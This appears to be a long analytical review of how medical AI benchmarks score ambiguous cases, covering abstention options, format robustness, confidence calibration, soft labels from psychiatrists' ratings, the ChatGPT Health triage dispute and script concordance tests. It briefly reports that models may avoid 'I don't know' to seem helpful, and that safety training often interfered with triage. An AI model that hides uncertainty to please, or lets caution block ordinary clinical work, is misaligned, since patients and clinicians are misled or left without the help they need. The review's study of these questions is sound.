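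Including "I don't know" as an option reduced wrong choices on average, although the paper's abstract says that merely including it increases them, as it did in some models. The average rates of wrong choices were 68%, 62% and 74% without the option, and fell by 3 to 10 points with it. On the JAMA cases, only 4 of the 17 models shifted towards "I don't know" as one would expect. Some of the others moved from wrong options to "None of the above", and the rest, including GPT-5.2, moved towards wrong options. GPT-5.2's wrong choices rose by 3 points on the JAMA cases, or about 12 of its 400 cases, and fell by 2 points on MedQA. When it reasoned step by step first, the pattern reversed, with a rise of 7 points on MedQA and a fall of 6 points on the JAMA cases. Changes this small and erratic may be mostly noise, but some small models made 10 to 30 points more wrong choices when they reasoned first.

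Guo and colleagues attribute this to training on human feedback, in which people reward answers that seem helpful and a model may learn to avoid non-answers. They didn't test this explanation. It would account for the rare use of "I don't know", but not for why adding an option that models hardly ever pick should lead them to choose wrong answers more often. The instructions offer a simpler explanation. When "None of the above" is the only alternative to the listed answers, an uncertain model can use it to express doubt. Once "I don't know" is added, the instructions reserve "None of the above" for models that are confident. An uncertain model that also avoids "I don't know" then has only the wrong options left.

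These results concern how models express uncertainty, which is closer to ambiguity than what Bedi and colleagues tested, but CLEAR doesn't record which cases physicians found uncertain. A model that answered "I don't know" to every question would therefore look perfectly humble. A benchmark can distinguish justified doubt from evasion only if it establishes which cases are ambiguous, as some newer benchmarks with an "ambiguous" verdict try to do.

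### Do answers survive a change of format?

*ReMedQA* (Cocchieri, Ragazzi and colleagues, 2026) tests 11 models on each question in seven formats. Besides the standard format, it uses versions with the right option in last place, with no letters on the options, with Roman numerals instead of letters, with "None of the provided options" in place of the right option, and with no options at all. Another version asks for the three wrong options. The ReAcc score is the share of questions that a model gets right in all seven formats, and ReCon is the share on which it gives the same answer in all seven, right or wrong.

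GPT-5-mini had the best results. Its accuracy averaged 84.4% across three sets of exam questions, but its reliability scores were only 58.0% (ReAcc) and 62.8% (ReCon). On MedQA alone, those scores were 65.9% and 68.2%, compared with 34.0% and 37.9% for Llama 3.3 70B. Models with extra medical training were no more reliable than general ones.

Much of the gap comes from the format in which "None of the provided options" is the correct answer. GPT-5-mini scored 64.1% in that format and between 81% and 91% in six others. Since ReAcc counts only questions that a model gets right every time, GPT-5-mini's ReAcc could not have exceeded 64.1%. The low score therefore largely repeats Bedi and colleagues' finding. Changes such as Roman numerals lowered the large models' scores only slightly.

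Cocchieri and colleagues kept the vignettes word for word and rewrote only the final question, for the version without options. ReMedQA therefore can't show whether a model's answer stays the same when the case itself is reworded, and they name paraphrasing as future work.

In one test, three leading models were given MedQA's answer options without the questions. They still chose the answer marked correct about 40% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. The options may contain clues, such as one being more specific than the rest, or the questions, which are public, may have been in the models' training data. Part of a MedQA score therefore doesn't depend on using the information about the patient.

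ReMedQA measures robustness but handles ambiguity badly. Its scoring rules count a free-text answer that matches two of the original options as both wrong and inconsistent. A model that replied "surgery or antibiotics, depending on what the patient prefers" would fail on both measures. A model that chose surgery in one format and antibiotics in another would also fail on both, even though physicians are divided between the same two treatments.

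### Making the model ask

*MEDIQ* (Li, Balachandran and colleagues, 2024) deliberately created clinical ambiguity by cutting MedQA vignettes down to the patient's age, gender and main complaint. In one case, a 40-year-old woman has trouble sleeping, a poor appetite and tiredness, and the question asks for the best treatment. A sleeping pill looks reasonable until the rest of the record adds hopelessness, poor concentration and weight loss, which suggest depression. At each turn, the model being tested could either answer or question a simulated patient, a second language model that replied with facts from the hidden record.

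| What the model had | GPT-3.5 | Llama 3 70B |
|---|---|---|
| The whole vignette | 55.8% | 84.7% |
| Age, gender and complaint only | 45.6% | 58.5% |
| The same, and permission to ask | 42.2% | 55.1% |
| The same, and the best method of deciding when to ask | 50.2% | 60.9% |
| No patient information | 36.7% | 46.3% |

Both models did worse when they were allowed to ask questions. In most cases they asked nothing, and when they did ask, they often repeated themselves or asked for facts that the record didn't contain. The best method had the model explain what information was still missing and rate its confidence on a five-point scale, do this three times, and ask another question if the average rating was too low. This recovered about half of GPT-3.5's loss.

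Llama 3 70B led GPT-3.5 by 29 points on the full vignette, but by only 11 when both had to find the facts themselves, even with the best method. These models are now several generations old, so the figures are of historical interest, but the standard test can't show this change at all.

A simpler approach is to add "seek more information" to the options. Kim, Podlasek and colleagues (2025) included it in 53 of the 100 questions they wrote to mislead models for *Limitations of large language models in clinical problem-solving arising from inflexible reasoning*. In one vignette, a patient on blood thinners seems to have a brain bleed but is also described as having no brain. Five physicians averaged 66%, and the best model, DeepSeek-R1, scored 52%.

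On 20 of the questions, most of the physicians disagreed with the key. Kim and colleagues argue that these questions are not flawed, because DeepSeek-R1 usually gave the same answer to each one over 15 runs, whereas its answers to an ambiguous question should vary. But consistent answers don't rule out ambiguity, because a model can choose the same one of two defensible treatments every time, just as the model in the 100-question example always gave the majority's answer.

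### Does stated confidence track accuracy?

A forced choice would hide less if the model also reported how sure it was. Boie, Reis and colleagues (2026), in *Calibration of Self-Reported Confidence and Accuracy of Large Language Models*, asked six models 2,000 MedMCQA questions, 100 from each of 20 specialties, and then had each model rate its certainty from 0 to 100. They grouped the answers by stated confidence and compared each group's confidence with its accuracy:

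expected calibration error = sum over groups of (share of questions in the group × gap between accuracy and average confidence)

Suppose a model is 95% confident on each of 80 questions and gets 90% of them right, and is 70% confident on each of another 20 and gets 60% right. Its calibration error, the average gap between confidence and accuracy, is 0.8 × 0.05 + 0.2 × 0.10 = 0.06, or 6 percentage points.

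| Model | Accuracy | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 88.6% | 0.060 |
| GPT-5 | 91.1% | 0.063 |
| GPT-5-mini | 88.6% | 0.091 |
| GPT-5-nano | 84.6% | 0.092 |
| Gemini 2.5 | 90.4% | 0.094 |
| GPT-4o | 85.7% | 0.127 |

Confidence tracked accuracy fairly well in the two best-calibrated models. Higher accuracy did not guarantee better calibration, since Gemini 2.5 ranked second for accuracy but fifth for calibration. The true calibration errors may be smaller than reported because Boie and colleagues calculated them within specialties. With 100 questions spread evenly over four confidence groups, chance alone would give a perfectly calibrated model an error of about 0.05.

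However, a model's confidence ratings can be well calibrated without showing which of its answers are doubtful. A model that reported 90% confidence on every question and got 90% right would have no calibration error, but its ratings would be useless for finding the 10% it got wrong.

Ambiguity also makes the rating hard to interpret. On the appendicitis question, a model could be certain that surgery is defensible but only 60% sure that the key says so. Reporting the 60% would give it the better calibration score. The average error was 0.041 for skin disease but 0.141 for social and preventive medicine, where the models were most overconfident. Boie and colleagues suggest that answers in that specialty may be more open to dispute, but they didn't control for difficulty. Preventive medicine also depends heavily on national programmes, and MedMCQA's keys follow India's.

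### The dispute over ChatGPT Health

In 2026 the forced choice became the subject of a public argument. OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a consumer tool for health questions, on 7 January. Within days, Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues had sent it 960 messages for their study, *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (2026). They wrote 30 scenarios in two versions, with and without test results and examination findings, and made 16 variants of each version by changing details such as the patient's race. The tool had to choose one of four letters, which stood for staying at home, seeing a doctor within weeks, seeing one within 24 to 48 hours, or going to the emergency department now. The prompt included the line "If you would normally ask clarifying questions, still choose the best TRIAGE option".

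ChatGPT Health under-triaged 52% of emergencies (33 of 64 responses), a finding that made headlines. All 64 responses came from two scenarios, an asthma attack and diabetic ketoacidosis (a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood). The tool under-triaged the asthma attack in 28 of 32 responses and the ketoacidosis in 5 of 32.

In *Benchmark bickering*, Kucharski quotes a member of OpenAI's health team who objected on X that the researchers had demanded a multiple-choice answer after one message and prevented follow-up questions, and that about 85% of the failures came from a single scenario. When OpenAI reran the published cases and let the model respond naturally, the model's replies included requests for more context in over 80% of the worrying cases. Kucharski also quotes a preprint in which a group at Macquarie University argued that the under-triage rate depends heavily on the format.

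One referee had already raised both objections, according to the published peer review file. Ramaswamy and colleagues replied that fixed choices make results reproducible and leave less room for interpretation afterwards. They conceded that a single letter can't capture hedged advice with several contingencies, and added this to the paper's limitations. They also tested four textbook emergencies, including stroke and meningitis, and the tool got all 128 responses right. They still called their error rates a likely lower bound, because real patients describe their symptoms less clearly than a vignette does. That argument would be more convincing if the tool had been free to ask about anything unclear.

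OpenAI is right about the 52% figure. The referee pointed out that the 16 variations hardly changed the answers, so the figure rests on two cases rather than 64. With the four textbook emergencies included, the rate is 33 of 192, or 17%, but that isn't a reliable estimate for emergencies in general either.

The asthma failure is harder to dismiss. The patient had been wheezing for 12 hours despite four doses of a rescue inhaler, and in one version a blood test showed raised carbon dioxide, a sign that breathing may soon fail. In its explanations, the tool noted that the patient could still speak in full sentences and recommended a prompt evaluation. Some of the shortfall may come from the answer options, since none of them meant "see someone today". But the explanations wouldn't have told a patient to call an ambulance either. OpenAI's rerun doesn't settle the matter, because a model that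 asks for more context has not told the patient to go to hospital.

The tool's stated confidence averaged 79% on correct answers and 76% on wrong ones, and among responses to the same vignette it didn't predict which were correct.

Half of the scenarios had two acceptable answers, because the physicians who set the answer key considered two neighbouring levels of urgency reasonable. ChatGPT Health gave an acceptable answer in 96% of responses to these scenarios, compared with 66% for those with only one acceptable answer. The higher score doesn't show that it handles ambiguity well, because a program that always answered "within 24 to 48 hours" would score 93% on the scenarios with two acceptable answers and 33% on the rest.

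## How can a benchmark record more than one acceptable answer?

A benchmark can record how strongly physicians support each option. It can also add a verdict for cases that nobody can settle, or sort recommendations into those a good plan must include, those it may include and those that would do harm. Researchers have tried all three methods since 2025. Each keeps information that a single-answer key omits, but the published scores use little of it, and collecting it takes a lot of physicians' time.

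### Rating every option separately

*Moving Beyond Medical Exams* (Lamparth, Grabb and colleagues, 2025) introduced MENTAT, a set of 203 questions about psychiatric care with five options each. Nine practising US psychiatrists wrote, checked and rated the material without help from language models. The 50 diagnosis, 47 treatment and 49 monitoring questions each have one correct answer. The 28 triage and 29 documentation questions are deliberately ambiguous. They ask, for example, whether to admit someone against their will, how to summarise a long intake report, or which billing code fits a visit. The right code depends partly on how complex the psychiatrist thinks the visit was.

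Nobody rated the options on the 146 single-answer questions. One psychiatrist wrote each question and another checked it, so some of these may be ambiguous too. One asks for "a reasonable medication to start" in a ten-year-old with trauma symptoms, and psychiatrists could easily disagree about which to choose.

For the 57 ambiguous questions, eight psychiatrists rated each of the five options from 0 to 100 for how valid an answer it was. They could give several options a high rating, or none. In the re-marking of MedQA, by contrast, physicians rarely ticked more than one option. The website the psychiatrists used showed the options in random order, started each slider at a random position, and varied the patient's gender. They had to move all five sliders before continuing.

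The eight psychiatrists completed 657 ratings of whole questions, an average of 11.5 for each of the 57 questions. If each person had rated every question once, there would have been only 456 ratings, so at least 201 came from someone who had already rated that question. The labels therefore reflect fewer independent opinions than the average suggests. At least four of the five psychiatrists who wrote the questions also rated them, and they may have remembered which answer they had intended.

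Lamparth and colleagues checked that the experts disagreed by calculating Krippendorff's alpha, a measure of agreement, which ranged from slightly below 0 to 0.8 across the questions. They kept even the questions with the lowest agreement, since dropping them could have removed the ambiguity they wanted to record.

### From ratings to soft labels

Lamparth and colleagues used only the order of each person's ratings instead of averaging the scores, because one psychiatrist may give a good option 90 points and another may give it 60. If someone gives option A 90 points and option B 70, that counts as one win for A over B, and ties don't count. Five options make ten pairs, so each completed question yields up to ten comparisons.

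They then fitted a Bradley-Terry model, a standard way to turn wins and losses into a ranking, for example of sports teams. It gives each option a strength, β, such that

P(A beats B) = exp(βA) ÷ (exp(βA) + exp(βB))

The strengths for each question add up to zero. Raters also differ in how sharply they separate good options from bad ones, so the full model has an offset and a slope for each rater:

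P(A beats B for this rater) = 1 ÷ (1 + exp(−[offset + slope × (βA − βB)]))

With an offset of 0 and a slope of 1, this is the same as the first formula. A last step, called a softmax, turns the strengths into soft labels that add up to 100%:

soft label of A = exp(βA) ÷ the sum of exp(β) over all the options

One of the triage questions describes a man in hospital with a bone infection who believes that he is Jesus and can heal himself. He is now well enough to leave and has agreed to take his antibiotics, but he still holds the belief and talks to himself. Suppose there are only three options (invented here): transfer him to a psychiatric ward, send him home with an appointment within days, or send him home without follow-up. In ten ratings, the ward beats the appointment six times, and each of them beats no follow-up nine times. With every offset at 0 and every slope at 1, the result is:

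| Option | Comparisons won, of 20 | Strength (β) | Soft label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychiatric ward | 15 | 0.91 | 55% |
| Appointment within days | 13 | 0.57 | 39% |
| No follow-up | 2 | −1.47 | 5% |

The model gives the ward a 58% chance of beating the appointment, close to the six wins in ten. With the same strengths, the chance would be 66% for a rater with a slope of 2, who separates options more sharply, and 54% for a rater with a slope of 0.5.

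A softmax never returns exactly zero, so an option that every psychiatrist rejected would still keep a small share. In the example, a model would get a better score for putting 5% of its confidence on sending a psychotic patient home without follow-up. On a question with several bad options, these small shares add up. Lamparth and colleagues therefore set the labels of clearly wrong options to zero. Rescaling the other two labels to add up to 100% would make them 58% and 42%.

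The offset is harder to justify. Lamparth and colleagues say it captures habits such as how a rater breaks ties, and they interpret the positive offsets of all eight raters as a tendency to pick one favorite. But with a positive offset, the two options' chances of winning add up to more than 100%. If they are equally strong and the offset is 1, each has a 73% chance of beating the other. The offsets may also be positive because of how the comparisons were recorded. If the winner is always entered first, a larger offset makes every recorded result more likely under the formula, whatever the rater's habits. The offset doesn't appear in the softmax, so it affects the labels only indirectly.

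A bigger problem is that the method ignores how far apart the ratings are. Suppose all eight psychiatrists give the ward 95 and the appointment 90. The ward wins every comparison and gets almost the whole label. The label would be the same if they gave the appointment 5. A soft label therefore measures which option experts prefer, but building an acceptable set requires knowing which options they would accept. Lamparth and colleagues have published the original ratings, which contain that information, so other researchers could build acceptable sets by, for example, including every option with an average rating above 50.

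### Do the low triage scores show that models struggle with ambiguity?

The OpenAI and Anthropic models did well on the questions with one answer and badly on the ambiguous ones:

| Task | Average accuracy of OpenAI and Anthropic models |
|---|---|
| Treatment | 93% |
| Diagnosis | 91% |
| Monitoring | 78% |
| Triage | 48% |
| Documentation | 45% |

Lamparth and colleagues conclude that the models "struggle significantly" with ambiguous tasks. In a summary, Stanford AI Lab likewise attributes the drop to the tasks' complexity and ambiguity, and calls it a limitation of current AI. However, accuracy scoring gives credit for only one option per question. A model that chose the appointment in the example above would score zero, although that option has a soft label of 39%. Lamparth and colleagues considered measures that compare a model's probabilities with the soft labels, but probabilities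 were not available for most of the commercial models.

If models always narrowed the choice to the two leading options and then picked one at random, they would score 50%, which is close to their actual score. A psychiatrist might not do much better, since individual experts also score low on contested cases, as the radiologists in Elangovan and colleagues' study did.

Lamparth and colleagues report no score for psychiatrists on MENTAT. They say the benchmark can show only whether a model equals humans, not whether it surpasses them, but even showing that a model equals humans requires a human score. They could calculate one from the ratings they already have by leaving out one psychiatrist at a time, building the labels from the other seven, and checking how often the left-out psychiatrist's top-rated option matches the top option in those labels. The models' 48% would be a sign of weakness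 if psychiatrists scored 80%, but not if they scored about 50%.

The wording of some questions partly justifies recording only one correct answer. The question about the man with the bone infection asks how "most consultation psychiatrists" would triage him, so the most common answer among psychiatrists is correct by definition, even if others are defensible. But this tests whether a model can predict what psychiatrists do, and a model could get it wrong and still give the patient reasonable care.

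There is some evidence that the models have real weaknesses. Lamparth and colleagues reviewed the failures and concluded that safety training often interfered with triage, and that models missed relevant facts in long reports. Changing the patient's gender also changed triage accuracy, which averaged 59% for men, 51% for women and 34% for non-binary patients across all models, although the psychiatrists' ratings did not differ significantly by gender. A model that always preferred a defensible minority option would score the same for all three groups, so at least some of these answers changed for no medical reason.

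A direct test would be to check how the psychiatrists rated the options the models chose. An average rating of 80 would mean that the models mostly picked good alternatives, while an average of 10 would mean that they made mistakes. It would also help to compare triage questions on which the experts agreed with those on which they disagreed, because triage differs from diagnosis in more than ambiguity. *AcuityBench* (2026), a test of how well models judge urgency, similarly uses physicians' agreement to separate clear cases from ambiguous ones. It measures accuracy on the clear cases and, on the ambiguous ones, how well models reflect physicians' uncertainty.

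The margins of error are also wide. Each model answered about 25 triage questions, so one question is worth 4 points and a typical score has a margin of about 19 points either way. The paper gives a margin of only 3 points for the average of the OpenAI and Anthropic models, but that figure treats the models as independent, even though they all answered the same few questions.

Seven open models, including versions of Google's Gemma 3 and Alibaba's Qwen3, scored 60% to 76% on triage, well above the 46% of OpenAI's o1, but the comparison may not be fair. Lamparth and colleagues also tested open models with three worked examples in the prompt. Six of these seven have identical scores in every category with and without the examples, probably because the same results were entered in both tables. The examples raised the triage score of Llama 3.1 8B, an older model, from 50% to 64%. If the duplicated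 results came from prompts with examples, the examples could explain much of the newer models' lead.

Newer models have superseded all the models tested. The OpenAI and Anthropic models, such as GPT-4o, o1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, date from 2024, so their scores are weak evidence about current systems. In slides from 2026, Lamparth and colleagues still conclude more generally that a strong MedQA score does not guarantee good clinical decisions. That caution is reasonable, but the triage and documentation scores don't establish it without a human baseline.

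### A separate verdict for cases nobody can settle

*CliniCARE-Bench* (Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) allows four verdicts: "yes", "no", "indeterminate: lack of data" and "indeterminate: medically ambiguous". It has 750 cases, with each of 25 kinds of audit question applied to 30 patients. It uses real, anonymised patient records from one US hospital. The system being tested must search the record itself and can consult a library of clinical guidelines.

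One question is whether a patient in intensive care developed acute kidney injury within 48 hours of a CT scan. Creatinine, a waste product in the blood, rises when the kidneys fail. An increase of at least 0.3 mg/dL over the patient's baseline, or to at least 1.5 times the baseline, counts as an injury. These invented patients show how the rules work:

| Baseline creatinine | After the scan | Verdict |
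|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 1.4 | Yes |
| 1.0 | 1.1, then 1.0 | No |
| 1.0 | 1.1, with no second test | Lack of data |
| 4.0, on long-term dialysis | 5.2 | Medically ambiguous |

The third patient's creatinine may have peaked after the only test, and another measurement could have settled the question. More tests wouldn't settle it for the fourth patient, because dialysis removes creatinine from the blood and the usual thresholds no longer apply. The distinction is useful because a hospital can look for missing data but needs an expert to interpret an ambiguous case.

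However, each case still has one correct verdict, and a system that confuses the two kinds of "indeterminate" gets no credit. The benchmark records that a case is ambiguous but not which answers are defensible. It also bases ambiguity on written rules rather than measured disagreement among physicians. Some physicians might say that the question doesn't apply to the dialysis patient.

Three AI systems, built on Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, produced most of the reference verdicts. They received the full decision rules, and the majority verdict became the reference. They agreed on 556 cases, split 2–1 on 183, and gave three different verdicts on the other 11, which went to clinicians.

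Clinicians then checked a sample and agreed with the reference on all 46 unanimous cases but on only 18 of the 24 split ones. If that rate holds for all 183 split cases, about 46 reference verdicts, or 6% of the benchmark, are wrong. The real figure could be higher, because the clinicians read the three systems' reports and did not search the records themselves. Two clinicians who reviewed the same 25 cases agreed on 80% of them.

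Sixteen systems took the test, and their accuracy ranged from 65.3% to 76.1%. Chatrath and colleagues also report how often each system gave a definite answer when the reference was indeterminate, and how often it did the reverse:

| System | Accuracy | Definite when it should be indeterminate | Indeterminate when it should be definite |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 76.1% | 38.7% | 7.7% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 75.6% | 32.0% | 10.5% |
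| GLM-5.2 | 73.6% | 42.0% | 7.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 72.7% | 21.3% | 11.2% |
| MiniMax M3 | 65.9% | 55.3% | 10.5% |
| Qwen 3.7 Plus | 65.3% | 46.0% | 14.0% |

Overall accuracy is a poor measure of how a system handles uncertainty. The published rates imply that 150 of the 750 cases were indeterminate. A system that never expressed uncertainty but got the other 600 cases right would score 80%, higher than any of the sixteen systems.

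Every system was wrongly definite at a higher rate than it was wrongly indeterminate, and Chatrath and colleagues conclude that all of them abstain too little. But there are four times as many definite cases as indeterminate ones, so the higher rate can come from fewer errors. Claude Opus 5 was wrongly definite on 48 cases and wrongly indeterminate on 63, so it abstained on slightly more cases than are indeterminate in the reference. Its main problem was abstaining on the wrong cases. MiniMax M3 was wrongly definite on 83 cases and wrongly indeterminate on 63, so it did abstain too little overall. Ambiguity was especially hard to recognise. When a system called a case medically ambiguous, the reference label matched only 26% to 65% of the time, depending on the system.

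In one case, a patient with cirrhosis was confused and had fluid in the abdomen. Nobody had sampled the fluid, so the record could neither confirm nor rule out an infection that might have caused the confusion. Thirteen of the sixteen systems still gave an unjustified definite answer, with stated confidence between 78% and 100%. One of them, GPT-5.6 Sol, answered "no" even though its response mentioned the missing test.

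The ranking at the top is uncertain because the ten best systems are within 5.4 points of one another, about the share of references that may be wrong. GPT-5.5, which came first, also voted on the reference verdicts. It led Claude Opus 5 by half a point, or about four cases, and its vote could have decided about four of the 183 split cases.

### Required, acceptable and unsafe recommendations

A treatment plan usually has several parts, so a benchmark can judge each part separately. *Doctorina MedBench* (Kozlova, Salavei and colleagues, 2026) describes 254 invented cases in which an AI system questions a simulated patient and then recommends tests and treatment. For each case, physicians list required and acceptable tests. Required tests raise the score, acceptable ones leave it unchanged, and any unexpected test lowers it. Treatments have similar categories, plus one for contraindicated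 treatments, which would be unsafe for that patient.

Labelling each action "required" or "acceptable" works well for optional extras. If a blood test is reasonable but not essential, a system can order it or leave it out without losing points. The labels work less well for alternatives, such as surgery and antibiotics for uncomplicated appendicitis. A plan with only one of these treatments loses points if both are "required", and a plan with neither loses nothing if both are "acceptable". The answer key also needs a rule that the plan must include at least one of the two.

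The published results don't show whether the categories help. Kozlova and colleagues report no score for tests, and their treatment score doesn't mention acceptable items at all:

treatment score = matching ÷ (matching + extra + missing + different)

Suppose the reference lists three treatments, and a system recommends all three plus a harmless fourth. If the fourth counts as "extra", the score falls from 100% to 75%, just as it would if it were dangerous. A separate safety check is meant to catch dangerous plans.

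Doctorina, the developers' own product, scored 54.5% on treatment, compared with 37.6% for GPT-5. It passed the safety check in 99.6% of cases and GPT-5 in 98.8%, a difference of two cases. Cases with no applicable safety condition also pass, which may partly explain these high rates. The comparison was also uneven, because GPT-5 received only a brief instruction to imagine being a doctor and make a diagnosis. It averaged less than one exchange with the patient, compared with almost twelve for Doctorina. Kozlova and colleagues acknowledge that the results don't show their product is better than a properly instructed GPT-5.

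At least two physicians reviewed each case, but all the reviewers were affiliated with the company, and the researchers kept only the final lists. If one reviewer considered a drug acceptable and another considered it unsafe, the benchmark records only what they decided after discussion. A benchmark can therefore accept several answers without recording disagreement about which ones belong on the list.

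### What does it cost to record several answers?

The main drawback of collecting many ratings per question is the time it takes physicians. At the pace of the MedQA re-marking, MENTAT's 657 ratings would have taken about 47 hours. Collecting 11.5 ratings for each of the 1,273 questions in the MedQA test would take more than 1,000 hours, about four times as long as the re-marking did. Lamparth and colleagues say MENTAT has so few triage and documentation questions because of the effort involved.

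Small datasets make it hard to compare models. Reducing the margin of error on a triage score from 19 points to 5 would take nearly 400 questions, or about 4,400 ratings. Chatrath and colleagues avoided most of this work by letting AI systems propose the verdicts, but those verdicts were least reliable on the cases where the systems disagreed.

The labels also depend on who is on the panel. MENTAT's psychiatrists all work in the United States, a choice Lamparth and colleagues defend on the grounds that rules on involuntary admission, confidentiality and billing differ between countries. Even within one country, eight people are a small sample, and a different eight could favor another option. A soft label is less sensitive to this than a single key, because a change from a 5–3 split to a 3–5 split alters the soft label only slightly but reverses the keyed answer.

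If a benchmark accepts too many answers, almost any response will pass. On a five-option question, a random guess is right 20% of the time with one acceptable answer, but 60% of the time with three. A score can be corrected for this:

corrected score = (accuracy − chance) ÷ (1 − chance)

On five-option questions, correcting for lucky guesses lowers an accuracy of 80% to 75% when each question has one acceptable answer, and to 50% when each has three. The correction doesn't show whether a dangerous option was wrongly listed as acceptable.

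Benchmark developers have to decide how many experts must support an option before it counts as acceptable. If each of eight experts has a 5% chance of wrongly endorsing a particular bad option, and they make their mistakes independently, a rule requiring one endorsement accepts that option 34% of the time, while a rule requiring two accepts it 6% of the time. But the stricter rule also excludes legitimate minority views. A sound approach that 10% of physicians favor would get at least two votes on a panel of eight only 19% of the time. No vote threshold reliably keeps out errors while letting in minority views, so it helps to ask the experts for their reasons as well.

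Sometimes a question has several answers only because it leaves out an assumption. *Scalable Stewardship of an LLM-Assisted Clinical Benchmark with Physician Oversight* (2025) describes this problem in a test that asks models to calculate clinical scores from patients' notes. Many notes cover weeks or months, but the questions rarely say whether to calculate the score at admission, on the worst day or at discharge. Official rules also change. Under older US guidance, 40 mg of methadone a day was equivalent to 320 mg of morphine, but the current figure is 188 mg. A benchmark that accepted both numbers would give full marks to a model that used the outdated rule by mistake. It would be better to name the guideline in the question, or to store each answer with the rule it depends on.

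## How should a model be scored when the physicians on a panel disagree?

A benchmark that keeps every physician's answer still needs a rule for turning those answers into a score. It can give a model more credit for answers that more physicians chose, measure how closely the model's spread of answers matches the panel's, or accept any answer that enough physicians support. These rules reward different behavior, so a model that does best under one can lose points under another.

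### The script concordance test

Medical educators have scored people against divided panels for decades, using a format called the script concordance test. Each item gives a short case, a hypothesis about it and a new fact. The examinee rates how far the fact changes the hypothesis, from −2 (much less likely) through 0 (no effect) to +2 (much more likely). A panel of experts has already rated the same item, and the examinee's credit depends on how many of them gave the same rating:

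credit = experts who gave that rating ÷ experts who gave the most popular rating

Suppose a woman becomes short of breath a week after a hip operation, and the hypothesis is a blood clot in the lungs. The new fact is that her calves are not swollen. Ten experts rate it as follows:

| Rating | Experts | Credit |
|---|---|---|
| −2 | 1 | 0.2 |
| −1 | 5 | 1.0 |
| 0 | 3 | 0.6 |
| +1 | 1 | 0.2 |
| +2 | 0 | 0 |

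Both −1 and 0 are reasonable. Swelling would have suggested a clot in the leg, where most lung clots start, but many patients with a lung clot have normal-looking legs. The expert who chose +1 probably misread the question, since normal calves can't make a clot more likely. An examinee who makes the same mistake still earns 0.2, because the rule treats errors and minority opinions the same way.

The ten experts would average only 0.72 on this item. A score on a script concordance test therefore has to be compared with physicians' scores on the same items, and a score of 70% doesn't mean that 30% of the answers were wrong. Someone who always gave the panel's most common answer would score 100%, so the format favors a model that follows the majority, much as a single answer key does.

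### Language models and irrelevant facts

Liam McCoy, a neurology resident at the University of Alberta, and colleagues turned the format into a benchmark for language models. They described it first in a preprint, *Do Language Models Think Like Doctors?*, and then in *NEJM AI* in 2025. The benchmark has 750 items from ten datasets, nine of them previously unreleased. The human comparison groups were made up of 1,070 medical students, 193 residents and 300 attending physicians.

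The published version tested ten models. PcMED Project's *Do LLMs Reason as Well as Attending Physicians?*, a summary for clinicians, gives scores for five:

| Model | Score |
|---|---|
| o3 | 67.8% |
| GPT-4o | 63.9% |
| o1-preview | 58.2% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 55.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview | 52.1% |

The models matched or beat students on several of the tests but performed below senior residents and attending physicians. They chose the extreme ratings too often. Pittman's *Teaching AI to Think Like a Clinician* quotes the paper as saying that the models tuned for reasoning "underused the 0 response". According to McCoy's interview in The Gateway's *Medical AI lacks clinical reasoning, U of A researcher finds*, about 30% of the items contained a fact that should not change the diagnosis, and the models treated such facts as significant about 90% of the time.

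Errors of that kind could account for much of the 32 points by which the best model fell short of full marks. If a model wrongly picks −1 or +1 on 90% of the irrelevant facts, and each of those answers earns a third of the credit that 0 would earn, it loses about 18 points (0.3 × 0.9 × 0.67).

University of Alberta's *Doctors still outperform AI in clinical reasoning, study shows* (2025) adds that some recent improvements meant to help models reason have made the overconfidence worse. The ranking only partly supports this. GPT-4o, which doesn't reason at length before it answers, beat three reasoning models, but the top model, o3, is also a reasoning model. All five models date from 2024 or 2025.

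The scale may explain some of the misuse of 0, because the format does not define how large a change counts as +1. If a fact moves a model's estimate from 30% to 33%, the model could fairly choose either 0 or +1, while physicians may share an unspoken habit of rating small effects 0. Asking models for a probability before and after the new fact would show whether they misread the scale or overreacted to the fact. Misreading the scale is a less convincing explanation for the extreme ratings, since nobody should confuse a trivial change with a large one.

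Unlike McCoy's team, Hudon and colleagues (2025) conclude in *Teaching Clinical Reasoning in Health Care Professions Learners* that trained models can reliably simulate expert reasoning on script concordance tests. But AI generated the tests in that study, and a model may agree with experts more easily on items that a model wrote.

### Can an examinee win by always answering "no effect"?

Educators were arguing about the validity of script concordance tests long before anyone gave one to a language model. The most serious criticism is *Threats to validity in the use and interpretation of script concordance test scores* (Lineberry, Kreiter and Bordage, 2013), which reviewed the published studies and reanalysed the results of one test.

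Scoring keys based on a panel's ratings can be illogical. Suppose half the panel rates a fact −1, meaning it makes a diagnosis less likely, and the other half rates it +1, meaning it makes the same diagnosis more likely. Both ratings earn full credit and 0 earns none, even though the fact can't do both and the panel's average rating is 0.

They also found that extreme ratings earn less credit on average than ratings near the middle. Three invented items show why. The first has the same votes as the calf-swelling item:

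| Item | −2 | −1 | 0 | +1 | +2 | Credit for answering 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 5 | 3 | 1 | 0 | 0.6 |
| 2 | 0 | 2 | 6 | 2 | 0 | 1.0 |
| 3 | 0 | 1 | 3 | 5 | 1 | 0.6 |

When experts disagree, their votes tend to spread into the middle of the scale from both sides. An examinee who answers 0 every time, without reading the cases, scores 73%, slightly more than the 72% average of the experts who set the key. An examinee who always answers +2 scores 7%. In the real test that Lineberry and colleagues reanalysed, answering 0 throughout would have scored higher than most examinees who used the scale as intended, and examinees could have raised their scores drastically just by avoiding −2 and +2.

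The models in McCoy's results favor extreme ratings and avoid 0, which lowers their scores under this method, so their low scores reflect both poor judgement and a habit of choosing extreme ratings. An easy check would be to replace every −2 with −1 and every +2 with +1 in the models' answers and score them again. If the models then scored nearly as well as the physicians, their errors would be mostly in the strength of their ratings. The result for irrelevant facts would still hold, because a model that answers −1 when the fact is irrelevant has still changed its assessment for no reason.

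The third objection concerns reliability. Most studies had reported coefficient alpha (unrelated to Krippendorff's alpha), which measures whether examinees who do well on some items also do well on others. They had generally not accounted for how much scores would change with a different panel or if the same people retook the test. In the calf-swelling item, if two of the five experts who chose −1 had chosen 0 instead, the credit for the two ratings would have swapped. Lineberry and colleagues concluded that they could not recommend this kind of scoring.

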